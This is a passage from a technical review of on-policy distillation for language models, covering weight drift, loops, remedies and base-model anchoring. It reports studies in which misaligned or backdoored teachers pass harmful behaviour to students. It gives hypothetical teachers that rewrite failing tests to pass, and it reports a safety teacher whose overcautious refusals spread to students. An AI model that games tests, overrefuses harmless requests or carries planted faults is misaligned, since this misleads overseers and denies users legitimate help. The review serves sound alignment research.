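The number of updates could explain the difference in norms, even if distillation itself does nothing to restrain the student. According to the listed settings for the maths runs, reinforcement learning updated the weights once for every 8 problems and distillation once for every 16, at the same learning rate. The teacher would therefore get twice as many updates from one pass through the same data. Assuming updates of similar size, the student would move half as far as the teacher if they all pointed the same way. If they pointed in random directions, distance would grow with the square root of the number of updates, and the student would move 71% as far. The measured figure of 55% is between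 these two estimates. This is only a rough check, because the researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores and the runs may not have made equal numbers of passes.

### Students that moved further than a model trained by reinforcement learning

The opposite ordering appears in experiments with larger teachers. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs that started from the same SFT-trained Qwen3-8B-Base and used the same maths problems. One run used reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and the other used on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B. After rounding to BF16, reinforcement learning had left 77.2% of the weights unchanged and distillation 51.6%. The norm of the update was also substantially larger for distillation.

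Here the model trained by reinforcement learning is a sibling of the student, not its teacher. The teacher has four times as many parameters as the student, so their weights cannot be subtracted directly. The experiment shows that distillation can move a model further than reinforcement learning would have, but it does not show whether the student's behaviour changed more than its teacher's had.

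Two other comparisons of this kind point the same way. Yu, Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to solve geometry problems. Reinforcement learning changed its weights by 0.039%, and distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher changed them by 0.142%. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SAF-OPD*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths for 300 steps, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a task reward or both. The run with only the reward moved the weights least. Yet it averaged 44.3 on four maths benchmarks and the run with only the teacher averaged 44.1, so the extra movement brought no better scores. (The run with only the teacher had its own training settings, which may account for some of the difference.)

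### What might explain the two orderings

Learning rate can't explain the result of Shen and colleagues, who used 0.000001 and no KL penalty in both runs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also used a single rate for teachers and students. Learning rate may matter when comparing studies, since Piskorz and colleagues found that it had a larger effect than the source of the text on both forgetting and the share of weights that changed. It also weakens the comparison with SFT in the table above, because Yu, Ma and colleagues ran SFT at ten times the rate they used for distillation, and for three passes instead of one.

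The length of training also doesn't explain why Shen and colleagues' student moved further. Distillation ran for about 300 steps and reinforcement learning for about 1,000, and the researchers stopped each run when its scores had nearly levelled off. However, distillation used 64 answers per update and reinforcement learning used 512, and smaller batches give noisier updates.

A difference in base models is a more promising explanation, because distillation then pulls the student towards the teacher's other differences from it as well as the teacher's shift. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the student had learned to reason from a dataset unconnected with Qwen3-32B, so it probably had many habits that distillation would change.

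But sharing a base model doesn't predict the size of the update on its own. Among the seven distilled models that Yu, Ma and colleagues examined, Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a 4-billion-parameter teacher moved least, by 0.045%. A self-distilled model whose teacher had a worked solution in its prompt moved most, by 0.173%. The size of the teacher made almost no difference. When Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student with teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, between 50.3% and 51.7% of the student's weights stayed unchanged.

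The initial disagreement between teacher and student seems a better candidate than size or ancestry for explaining how far the student moves. A worked solution in the prompt can change a model's predictions a great deal, while a larger model from the same family may predict nearly the same tokens as a smaller one. Testing this would require comparing the KL between the two models before training with the size of the update, across many pairs.

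Most of the checkpoints from which these distances are measured had already gone through heavy post-training. The SFT that produced R1-Distill-1.5B had changed the weights of its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 11.9%. That is 24 times as much as the later reinforcement learning in JustRL changed them, and about 100 times as much as distillation from JustRL did. In Shen and colleagues' model, SFT had left only 8.1% of the weights unchanged. As with the small Qwen3 models, a student that stays close to such a checkpoint isn't necessarily close to a purely pretrained model.

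### Weight distance and behaviour

Two models can move very different distances from the same starting weights and still perform alike. Distillation from DeepScaleR raised R1-Distill-1.5B from 29.2 to 39.4 on AIME 2024, and SFT on DeepScaleR's answers raised it to 38.3, although SFT moved the weights 17 times as far.

Updates of the same size can also have different effects. Yu, Ma and colleagues took each of these two updates, kept only the strongest 1% of its directions in every weight matrix, and scaled the result back up to its original size, so those matrices were as far from the starting checkpoint as before. The model scored 41.5 with the trimmed distillation update, slightly more than with the full one, but only 1.7 with the trimmed SFT update. So the direction of an update matters at least as much as its length, and a student whose weights moved half as far as its teacher's has not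 necessarily changed its behaviour half as much.

A measure from *Policy Alignment* (2026) connects weights and behaviour more directly. The paper is about membership auditing, or working out whether a given prompt was in a model's training data. For each prompt, there is a direction in the weights that would most quickly bring the untrained student closer to the teacher. The measure is how far the student moved in that direction during distillation. The finished update pointed more strongly towards the teacher on training prompts than on others. This agrees with the results on longer problems, and suggests that the teacher's influence is weaker on prompts outside the training data. It doesn't establish that the student stays unchanged on those prompts, because the student could move in another direction.

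### The missing measurement

The most direct test would be to measure the KL divergence from the base model for both the teacher and its student, on training prompts and on others. No published study appears to report this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give a range of 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token on the teacher's side, but no matching figure for their students. *Policy Alignment* measures how far a student's behaviour on each prompt has moved from its starting checkpoint, but doesn't compare this with the teacher's movement. The excess-drift theorem of Wang, Zhao and colleagues concerns the same divergence, so measuring it would also show how large the predicted excess is in practice.

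It wouldn't be expensive, since it only requires sampling answers from the teacher and the student and scoring them with the base model. Each model should also score the other's answers, because distance from the base alone can't separate inheritance from a drift of the student's own. Suppose a teacher trained on maths has started to answer medical questions with long derivations, and consider two possible students:

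| Model | Answers directly | Writes a long derivation | Declines to answer | KL to the base, nats | KL to the teacher, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 | not needed |
| Teacher | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Student that takes over half the change | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Student that drifts on its own | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The last student is exactly as far from the base model as the teacher, but it inherited nothing except the fall in direct answers. Only the last column shows this difference. The student in the third row adopted half of the teacher's change in behaviour, but its KL to the base is only about a third of the teacher's. The ratio of KL divergences therefore doesn't measure the share of the teacher's shift that a student adopted.

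A student can have a low KL to its teacher and still answer badly. Piskorz and colleagues found stretches of their students' answers where the teacher and student agreed closely because both were almost equally unsure about every token. When they sampled from their science student at a temperature of 1, the entropy of both models rose above 7 nats, equivalent to choosing among more than 1,000 equally likely tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply. The same student still answered well at a temperature of 0.7. A comparison of distances should therefore report the sampling temperature, the entropy of each model and the quality of the answers.

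## Whether a teacher's faults are passed on and new ones appear

A teacher's distance from its pretrained model matters most when later training taught it something unwanted, such as giving harmful advice or rewriting failing tests. A student may copy such a fault. It may also develop one that the teacher almost never shows, because distillation can reinforce bad habits the student already had.

### Students of misaligned teachers

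In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a student model copies its teacher's faults. They made copies of three aligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each copy on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Each copy then served as a teacher for the model it was copied from. The training prompts were 240 harmless questions from outside the area the teacher was fine-tuned on.

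The on-policy students wrote their own answers and received only the teacher's probability for each sampled token. Other students learned from the teacher's answers, after a judge model had removed any that looked bad. Some of these copied the text by SFT, and others matched the teacher's full next-token distributions by forward KL. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful:

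| Model | Teacher | SFT on teacher's text | Forward KL on teacher's text | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

The students trained on text they wrote themselves became more misaligned than the SFT students and about as misaligned as the students trained to match the teacher's full distributions on the teacher's text.

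Askin and colleagues removed misaligned rollouts before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of all rollouts, but the students ended up just as misaligned. The fault must therefore have passed through the teacher's scores on harmless-looking text, not through scores that reinforced occasional bad answers from the students. An off-policy experiment supports this. When one faulty model wrote the answers and a different faulty model supplied the target probabilities, the student's pattern of misalignment followed that of the second model.

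The students were still less misaligned than their teachers. Askin and colleagues attribute this to filtering of the training text, but that can't explain the result in the main on-policy runs, which had no filter. The choice of prompts probably matters more. In a comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. On-policy students trained on the broad set of questions reached 67.2%, acquiring 79% of the teachers' increase. Those trained on competition maths reached only 24.5%, or 23% of the increase, although the maths set was six times as large. Even so, training on maths with a misaligned teacher more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers to medical and sports questions.

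Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that an unwanted trait planted in a teacher passed to students more strongly through on-policy distillation than through training on the teacher's text (*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*). According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping the teacher's token scores delays the transfer of hidden behaviour in some cases but doesn't reliably prevent it.

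Good traits transfer too. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a student became more robust to attacks when it learned on-policy from a teacher with safety-focused pretraining than when it learned from that teacher's text. Askin and colleagues also gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, and every method brought them back to nearly the original model's level. Aligned teachers had a more complete effect than misaligned ones, possibly because the models had extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning. This supports using earlier checkpoints as teachers to restore lost behaviour, as Zhipu does for GLM-5.

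The teachers tested by Askin and colleagues and by Fu, Zheng and colleagues acquired their faults through fine-tuning on examples. Neither group tested a teacher that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A student might copy that kind of cheating more easily, because reinforcement learning amplifies behavior the base model already samples, and a student with the same base would also sample it occasionally. But the teacher might cheat only on tasks where cheating had earned a reward, in which case distilling on other prompts would transfer less of the cheating.

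### Subliminal learning and a shared base model

Subliminal learning is a precedent for the transfer of faults through harmless-looking data. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student trained on a teacher's text can take on the teacher's traits even when the text is unrelated to them. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls developed the same preference. The effect appears mainly when the student and teacher started from the same model.

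Those students were trained with SFT on text the teacher wrote, so the original experiments were not on-policy. Askin and colleagues say theirs is the first on-policy test they know of.

Other follow-ups in 2026 still trained students on the teacher's text but tested a wider range of traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the trait was skill at predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, which the teacher had needed 50,000 examples to learn. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions could explain 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with the teacher's 92%. So the effect isn't limited to simple preferences, though the student learned only part of the skill.

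Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains, it concerns a single step of gradient descent from the shared weights. A short calculation for KL gives the idea. Let d be the small change in the weights that turned the shared model into the teacher, and s the student's own change so far. The KL between student and teacher on the training text is then approximately

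½ · (s − d)ᵀ F (s − d),

where F is a matrix that measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the predictions on that text. Training starts at s = 0, so the student's first step points in the direction F d. The overlap of that step with the teacher's change is dᵀ F d, which is never negative. If d was itself one step towards liking owls, then a small step that overlaps with it makes the student like owls more, whatever the text is about.

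The calculation does not depend on who wrote the text, and it holds for both directions of KL, which agree when the two models are close. It should therefore also apply to the first step of on-policy distillation. It may also explain why maths prompts passed on less misalignment. If the teacher's change barely affects its predictions on maths, dᵀ F d is small there. But the theorem doesn't cover a teacher that has moved a long way over thousands of steps.

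Whether a teacher's faults are passed on may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its hidden states, and finds subliminal learning only under low-rank training. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training (LoRA), so their results may overstate what happens when developers train all the weights.

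Among the released models, those that merge specialists with a common origin, such as MiMo-V2-Flash, come closest to meeting the conditions for subliminal learning. A small Qwen3 model has a different base from its teacher, which should weaken subliminal learning, but it can still copy faults that are visible in the teacher's probabilities.

### Loops that the teacher goes along with

An example from Thinking Machines shows a limit of its claim that reverse KL is "unhackable". A student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly by itself, gives low probabilities to the words that begin the wrong approach. But it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it.

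Repetition is a more damaging case of this. *MiniLLM* had already reported that small students lowered their KL with repeated strings. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in current recipes, with one student writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of maths prompts, the share of rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after it.

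The student and teacher were then given texts that repeated phrases from such loops more and more times. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between the two models by a factor of 63. Given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases, so training has little to correct once a loop is under way. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, distilled from Qwen3-8B, averaged 6.9% on nine maths benchmarks both before and after training. Its responses grew to 22,395 tokens on average, and 65.5% of them lacked a final answer in the required format.

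Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a pair of models that collapsed with one that did not. The table shows how the models behaved on three years of AIME problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Same model after distillation from Qwen3-4B | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
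| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Same model after distillation from JustRL-1.5B | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-4B never repeated itself severely, so its student's loops came from the student's own rare failures, not from copying the teacher. Cui and colleagues sampled answers from each student before training and ranked them by the teacher's average score per token. JustRL-1.5B, which was trained by reinforcement learning from its student's own checkpoint, gave higher scores to correct and shorter answers. Qwen3-4B gave its highest scores to overlong, repetitive answers that were almost never correct, so the preference that ruined its student was detectable before training began.

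The usual update, which gives each token only its own score, is enough to lengthen a loop. Suppose a student in a loop has a 90% chance of repeating the phrase, while the teacher, given the same text, has a 99% chance. Distillation pushes the student towards 99%, and if it gets there, the average loop grows from about 10 repetitions to about 100. The student is copying a weakness that rarely appears in the teacher's own output, because the teacher rarely starts a loop.

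Versions of the objective that count the KL divergence from the teacher on later tokens give the student an added incentive to start a loop. If the student differs from the teacher by 0.05 nats per token in ordinary reasoning, another 1,000 tokens add 50 nats to its penalty. In one of the loops that Yu, Yu and colleagues examined, the median KL was 0.0004 nats, so 1,000 tokens at that rate would add 0.4 nats.

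The collapse doesn't contradict Pinsker's inequality, which would rule it out if the KL over whole answers were small. If 99.4% of one model's answers reach the length limit and only 2.1% of another's do, the KL between them must be at least

0.994 · log(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 · log(0.006/0.979) ≈ 3.8 nats.

The student's answers averaged 8,160 tokens, so a KL of 3.8 nats over a whole answer is less than 0.0005 nats per token. A developer who watches only the average KL per token could see it fall nearly to zero while almost every answer never ends.

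Cui and colleagues' runs also included a penalty for drifting from the initial student, but its weight was very small (0.001) and it didn't prevent the collapse. A larger weight may still do less against loops than against other kinds of drift, because the collapsed student's answers were still highly probable under the initial student, which, like the teacher, assigns high probability to a loop continuing.

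### Scores on text the teacher would not have written

These failures have a common cause. A teacher's probabilities describe what is likely to come next in a text, and they are a good guide to what to write when the text so far resembles the teacher's own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes that text, which may not resemble the teacher's. After a wrong step, the likely continuation may build on the mistake, and after ten repetitions, the likely continuation is another repetition.

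In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in reasoning by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 904 competition problems, each of which it failed at least a quarter of the time. The student's KL divergence to a 4-billion-parameter teacher kept falling, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell in all five matched set-ups. A weaker student trained with the same code improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on school maths, so a fault in the code is unlikely to explain the drop. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated tests, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

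A teacher can even score wrong answers higher, on average, than correct ones. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* measures this by subtracting the teacher's average score on wrong answers from its average score on correct ones. The difference stayed negative for the strong but ineffective 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher mentioned earlier, and its student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed around 2% throughout.

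Averaging scores over an answer also makes its length matter. Suppose the 500 tokens of a wrong solution have an average score of −0.4. If the student adds 4,500 tokens of filler that score about zero, the average becomes −0.04, and a method that averages over each answer corrects the mistake only a tenth as strongly. A student can also score well by stopping early, because a restatement of the problem scores highly and the risky reasoning comes later. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports runs of both kinds. In one, the student ended up writing only extremely short answers, which still scored well.

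The teacher's confidence doesn't show which of its scores to trust. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that it falls as a student's reasoning gets longer but rises when the student gets stuck repeating itself. High confidence therefore doesn't mean the text is good, though low confidence may be a warning sign.

### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to leave bad rollouts out of training. Cui and colleagues excluded every answer that reached the length limit. The student began to collapse and then recovered, even though only about 10% of its rollouts were still used. They also started from a student that had already had SFT. It rarely wrote the kind of text the teacher overrated, and it never collapsed.

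Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, filter rollouts using a checker for the final answer. They keep a correct rollout only if the teacher gives the whole answer at least as high a probability as the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher's probability is no higher than the student's. This improved results even when the teacher had been trained from the student's own base model with GRPO, so such teachers can mislead too. But the filter depends on the checker. If a student passes the tests by rewriting them, the checker counts the program as correct, and a teacher with the same habit will give it at least as high a probability as the student does. The filter would then keep the rollouts that pass the fault on.

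Other remedies change the token scores. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports that clipping them or compressing them on a logarithmic scale eliminated both kinds of length exploitation. With clipping, the 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher whose student's answers had become very short without it produced the best student of the four teachers compared.

TIDE, a method by Yu, Yu and colleagues, limits negative scores and adds training on tokens that the student seldom samples. It replaces a negative score a with 2 · (exp(a/2) − 1), which can never fall below −2, so a score of −8.3 becomes −1.97. Without such a limit, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores had contributed nearly half of the gradient. TIDE also trains the student directly towards the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the 20% of positions where the student most underrates them. Either part alone brought the student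 of Qwen3-8B to between 18% and 19%, and the two together did slightly better.

Liu, Lou and colleagues reward a token when the teacher becomes more confident after it than after the student's other likely choices. This added 2.57 points for a 7-billion-parameter student across six maths and code benchmarks, and 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The method may backfire with students that are prone to loops, because the teacher is most confident inside a loop.

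The table gives average maths scores for the remedies that have a direct comparison. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Remedy | Student and teacher | Plain distillation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore answers that reach the length limit (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base from Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| SFT before distillation (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base from Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 16.4 |
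| TIDE (Yu, Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base from Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 20.3 |
| Drop rollouts where score and checker disagree (Gan and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base from its GRPO-trained version | 44.3 | 49.4 |

Some of the gain from SFT reflects a stronger starting point. TIDE shortened the answers from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens, but its student remained far below the teacher's 36.6.

### How far a teacher can serve as a safe anchor

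A penalty for diverging from the teacher protects a student only if the teacher behaves well and also scores the student's text sensibly. Testing the teacher's own answers checks the first condition but not the second. Qwen3-4B would have passed any test for repetition, yet its student still learned to repeat itself. Developers can check the second condition with little effort by sampling answers from the untrained student, ranking them by the teacher's scores and reading the top ones, as Cui and colleagues did.

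When a teacher is trained by reinforcement learning from the student's checkpoint, the student's text is similar to the teacher's own, which makes new faults such as loops less likely. JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B are both teachers of this kind, and neither caused a collapse in Cui and colleagues' runs. But the shared base also makes the student most likely to copy whatever else the teacher learned, including traits that don't show in the training text.

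Some remedies for new faults may also make it easier for the student to copy the teacher's faults. TIDE teaches the student tokens that it would almost never sample. Under reverse KL, the rarity of such tokens is one of the few things that keep a student from picking up a teacher's unusual habits. A developer who doubts the teacher's character would therefore want to use that half of the method sparingly.

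## Ways of putting the base model back into the objective

Plain on-policy distillation has no term for the student's base model. Developers can restore the base model's influence by changing the loss, adding prompts on which the base model acts as the teacher, or moving the trained weights partway back to the base model's weights. An important practical difference between these methods is which prompts the base model influences.

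### Taking over part of the teacher's shift

The most direct method is to set the reward scaling factor λ below 1, so that the student's target is a weighted geometric mean of the teacher and a reference model. The clearest example of deliberately damping a teacher's shift from the reference model is the Qwen3-4B experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which accuracy and answer length rose steadily with λ. They suggest using a lower λ to control how long a model reasons.

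The student gives up part of what the teacher learned, and λ doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a teacher's rate of correct proofs from 20% to 65%, and its rate of rewriting failing tests from 1% to 50%. The student's targets would be:

| λ | Correct proofs | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 24% |
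| 1 | 65% | 50% |

At λ = 0.5, the student keeps nearly half of the gain in proofs but only a sixth of the rise in test-rewriting. This apparently good trade depends entirely on the base model rarely rewriting tests. A valuable proof technique that the base model used 1% of the time would be suppressed just as much.

The penalty also applies only to the training prompts. Yang and colleagues tested their students only on the subjects used in training, so the results don't show whether a lower λ reduces forgetting in other subjects. Any λ other than 1 requires running the reference model on every rollout.

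If the student and teacher have different base models, the choice of reference affects how far the target is from the student's base. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where the student's base differs from the teacher's, the target at λ = 0.5 is 0.24 nats from the student's base if that base is the reference, but 0.46 nats if the teacher's base is. Applying half of the teacher's shift to the student's own base would move it only 0.07 nats, but this requires both base models.

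### A penalty for leaving the base model

A developer can also keep the usual loss and add a penalty with weight μ:

KL(student || teacher) + μ · KL(student || student's base).

Dividing this by 1 + μ gives the objective above, with λ = 1/(1 + μ). Equal weights correspond to λ = 0.5. A coefficient of 0.04, a common value for β in RLVR, would give λ = 0.96, and the 0.001 in Cui and colleagues' runs gives 0.999. Their students' target was almost the same as it would have been without a penalty, so those runs provide little evidence about the effect of a large penalty. A developer who copies a coefficient from reinforcement learning may constrain the student much less than expected.

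*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) describes two methods from 2026 that discourage or limit drift from the base model. Pailitao-MMSearch continues training in its own domain while applying a reverse KL penalty towards the base model on the student's answers to general prompts. HERD limits how far the student may drift from its previous checkpoint and from the base model.

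The base model can also be part of the target. Yu, Xu and colleagues set the separate KL coefficient in their training code to zero, but they build their artificial teacher on the student's base model, so the target still anchors the student to that model.

A penalty towards a recent copy of the student limits how fast the student changes but not how far it eventually gets from its base, because the copy moves too. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a forward KL to a copy that is replaced at regular intervals, to keep the student from drifting away from a solution that works. (Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token.)

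### A more restrained teacher

Developers could also apply the penalty during the teacher's own reinforcement learning. At the optimum, doubling the teacher's β has the same effect as distilling with λ = 0.5 and the teacher's base as the reference. But developers have to choose β before an expensive training run, whereas they can choose a different λ for each student of the same teacher. A strong penalty may also stop the teacher from finding a good strategy. On the other hand, if the penalty keeps the teacher from learning a fault, no student can copy that fault from it.

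The experiments so far don't test this properly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues included a penalty when they trained their maths teachers, but it was too weak to matter much. A useful test would be to train several teachers with different values of β and compare their students on prompts outside the training data.

### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

When later training has damaged a model, its earlier checkpoint can serve as the teacher. Thinking Machines tried this after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. The table shows how well each model answered questions about the documents and followed instructions:

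| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The model in the row above, after distillation from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers, so training on them already acted as a forward-KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. LoRA didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less about the documents.

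On-policy distillation then recovered four of the six lost points. Training used Tulu 3 prompts, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following requests unrelated to the documents. This may be why the teacher's ignorance of the documents did no harm. The loss pulled the student towards Qwen3-8B only on these prompts, and the student's score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%. If the prompts had been about the documents, the same loss would have pulled the student back towards not knowing the answers.

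Here the anchor returns the student to an earlier state, because the new training did not change the teacher. The method needs only the old checkpoint's log-probabilities. But the recovery started from 79%, so it is unclear how well the method would repair a drop to 45%. It also restores a post-trained model, along with any faults that model had.

The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar repair for a recommendation model. Its developers had fine-tuned Qwen3 to use special tokens that stand for items, and these could turn up in ordinary answers. To correct this, they used the original Qwen3 model of the same size as the teacher on 200,000 general questions. On-policy training cannot correct a mistake that the student doesn't make during training, so they sampled at a fairly high temperature to make the student produce the unwanted tokens often enough for the teacher to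 correct them. The report says that the model largely recovered its general ability and kept its skill at recommendation.

A repair stage could damage the new skill. According to Qiu, two methods from 2026, CaMOPD and UCMOPD, guard against this with a second teacher. The original model is the teacher on general prompts, and a frozen copy of the specialised model is the teacher on prompts from its own domain. CaMOPD takes three steps on general prompts for every step on domain prompts.

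### Replay during distillation

Base-preserving replay brings in the base model before the damage is done. Wang, Zhou and colleagues mixed additional prompts into the training data and used the base model as the teacher for them, with the same loss as for the rest. The objective is roughly

average of KL(student || teacher) on task prompts + average of KL(student || base) on replay prompts,

with each part weighted by its share of the data. Unlike with λ below 1, the two models don't compete over the same prompt. A student that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart could in principle match both teachers perfectly. Replay can therefore preserve old behaviour without giving up much of the new skill, but it also does nothing to damp the teacher's shift on the task prompts. If the teacher cheats on those, the student still learns to cheat.

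The main test used the student that had learned school maths (GSM8K) from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with plain distillation, replaying coding prompts raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training distribution. AIME 2025 rose by 6.67 points to 67.50, slightly above the original Qwen3-8B's score, while GSM8K fell by 0.18 points.

I find it odd that coding prompts help with competition maths. Perhaps they kept the student reasoning at length, which easier maths problems don't require. The gain on AIME is 16 more correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems), from a single training run. Scores on three of the eight benchmarks did not improve. I think the result is a good reason to try replay, but not a reliable estimate of its benefit.

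Qiu tested replay over a longer sequence, with a different anchor. The student, R1-Distill-1.5B, learned logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following from five teachers in turn, all of them public models that had started from the same checkpoint as the student. During each stage, the model from the end of the previous stage taught prompts from earlier subjects. The table gives the average score on 14 benchmarks:

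| Method | Average | Training steps | Hours on four A100 GPUs | Models to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher after another, no replay | 42.87 | 104 | 3.4 | Current teacher |
| 7 replay steps per stage | 46.66 | 132 | 4.1 | Current teacher and previous student |
| 7 replay steps per earlier subject in each stage | 48.95 | 174 | 5.8 | Current teacher and previous student |
| No replay, but a recovery stage at the end | 48.64 | 139 | 4.5 | The student from every stage |
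| All five teachers at once | 49.02 | 208 | 6.8 | All five teachers |

With enough replay, the student did about as well as one that learned from all the teachers together. But the number of replay steps grows with the square of the number of stages, so a long sequence would take a lot of compute. The larger replay budget also scored 1.19 points lower on the newest subject than the smaller one.

The original model is not used after the first stage. It couldn't have preserved what the student learned later, because it never learned those things itself. The previous student can preserve them, but it also passes on anything the student learned by mistake. Qiu's safety teacher complied with only 25.2% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the original student complied with 89.4%. Students trained with the smaller replay budget still complied with 71% to 83% of them, but those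 trained with the larger budget or a recovery stage complied with only 13% to 27%. Better protection against forgetting had made the students more like the overcautious teacher. The average score partly hides this because two of its three safety benchmarks give higher scores for refusals.

### Editing the weights afterwards

A developer who still has the weights from before training can also move a finished model part of the way back towards them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this with the Qwen3-4B model that had learned maths by self-distillation. In the simplest version, the new weights are the original weights plus half of the change made in training. For small updates, a model's logits change roughly in proportion to the change in its weights, so halving the change should resemble λ = 0.5. Unlike λ, it affects every prompt, including those far from the training data.

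Halving the change raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 58.7 to 62.3, close to the original 62.9. The logic puzzle score recovered less, rising from 74.5 to 76.4, while the original was 81.6. A second version also discarded all but the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. It raised the logic puzzle score to 79.4, but the AIME score fell from 56.4 to 50.2. This version kept about three quarters of the gain on AIME and regained more than two thirds of the loss on logic puzzles, with no further training. Its average over ten benchmarks hardly changed.

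The patch that Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose is more complicated. For selected attention matrices, they rotate the student's weight change so that it matches the teacher's as closely as possible. They then subtract a fraction of whatever in the teacher's change remains unmatched:

patched weights = student's weights − 0.4 · ( teacher's change − rotated student's change ).

This raised the GSM8K student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.83 to 65.00, just below the original model's, and left it at 93.48 on GSM8K. The reasoning is that the student and teacher are about equally good at the training task, so the part of the teacher's change that the student lacks probably matters little for that task and may be what harms other abilities. This explanation is incomplete, because the student had forgotten a good deal even though it lacked that part. The formula also doesn't simply bring the student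 closer to its base, since it pushes the weights against part of the teacher's change. The gain is 10 correct answers out of 240, which is weaker evidence for the method than readers might expect from the theory.

Merging weights can replace distillation when all the teachers come from the same checkpoint. Qiu used TIES, which keeps the largest 20% of each teacher's weight changes and combines them. The merged model averaged 52.29 on the 14 benchmarks, higher than any distilled student. Conditions were unusually favourable for merging, because no teacher's weights had changed by more than 0.5%. When Qiu merged the teachers one at a time, the average was still 50.42, but a judge model rated only 19.6% of the merged model's answers to one set of harmful requests as safe.

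### Access to the teacher's base model

Outside developers can usually get the student's base model, but often not the teacher's. When both models started from the same checkpoint, this makes no difference. When they didn't, it decides which methods are available:

| Method | Models needed besides the student and teacher | Teacher's base model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1, or a penalty towards the student's base | Student's base | No |
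| Teacher's shift applied to the student's base | Both base models | Yes |
| Stronger penalty in the teacher's training | Teacher's base, during that training | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoint as teacher | None, since the checkpoint is the teacher | No |
| Base-preserving replay | Student's base | No |
| Moving the weights part of the way back | Student's earlier weights | No |
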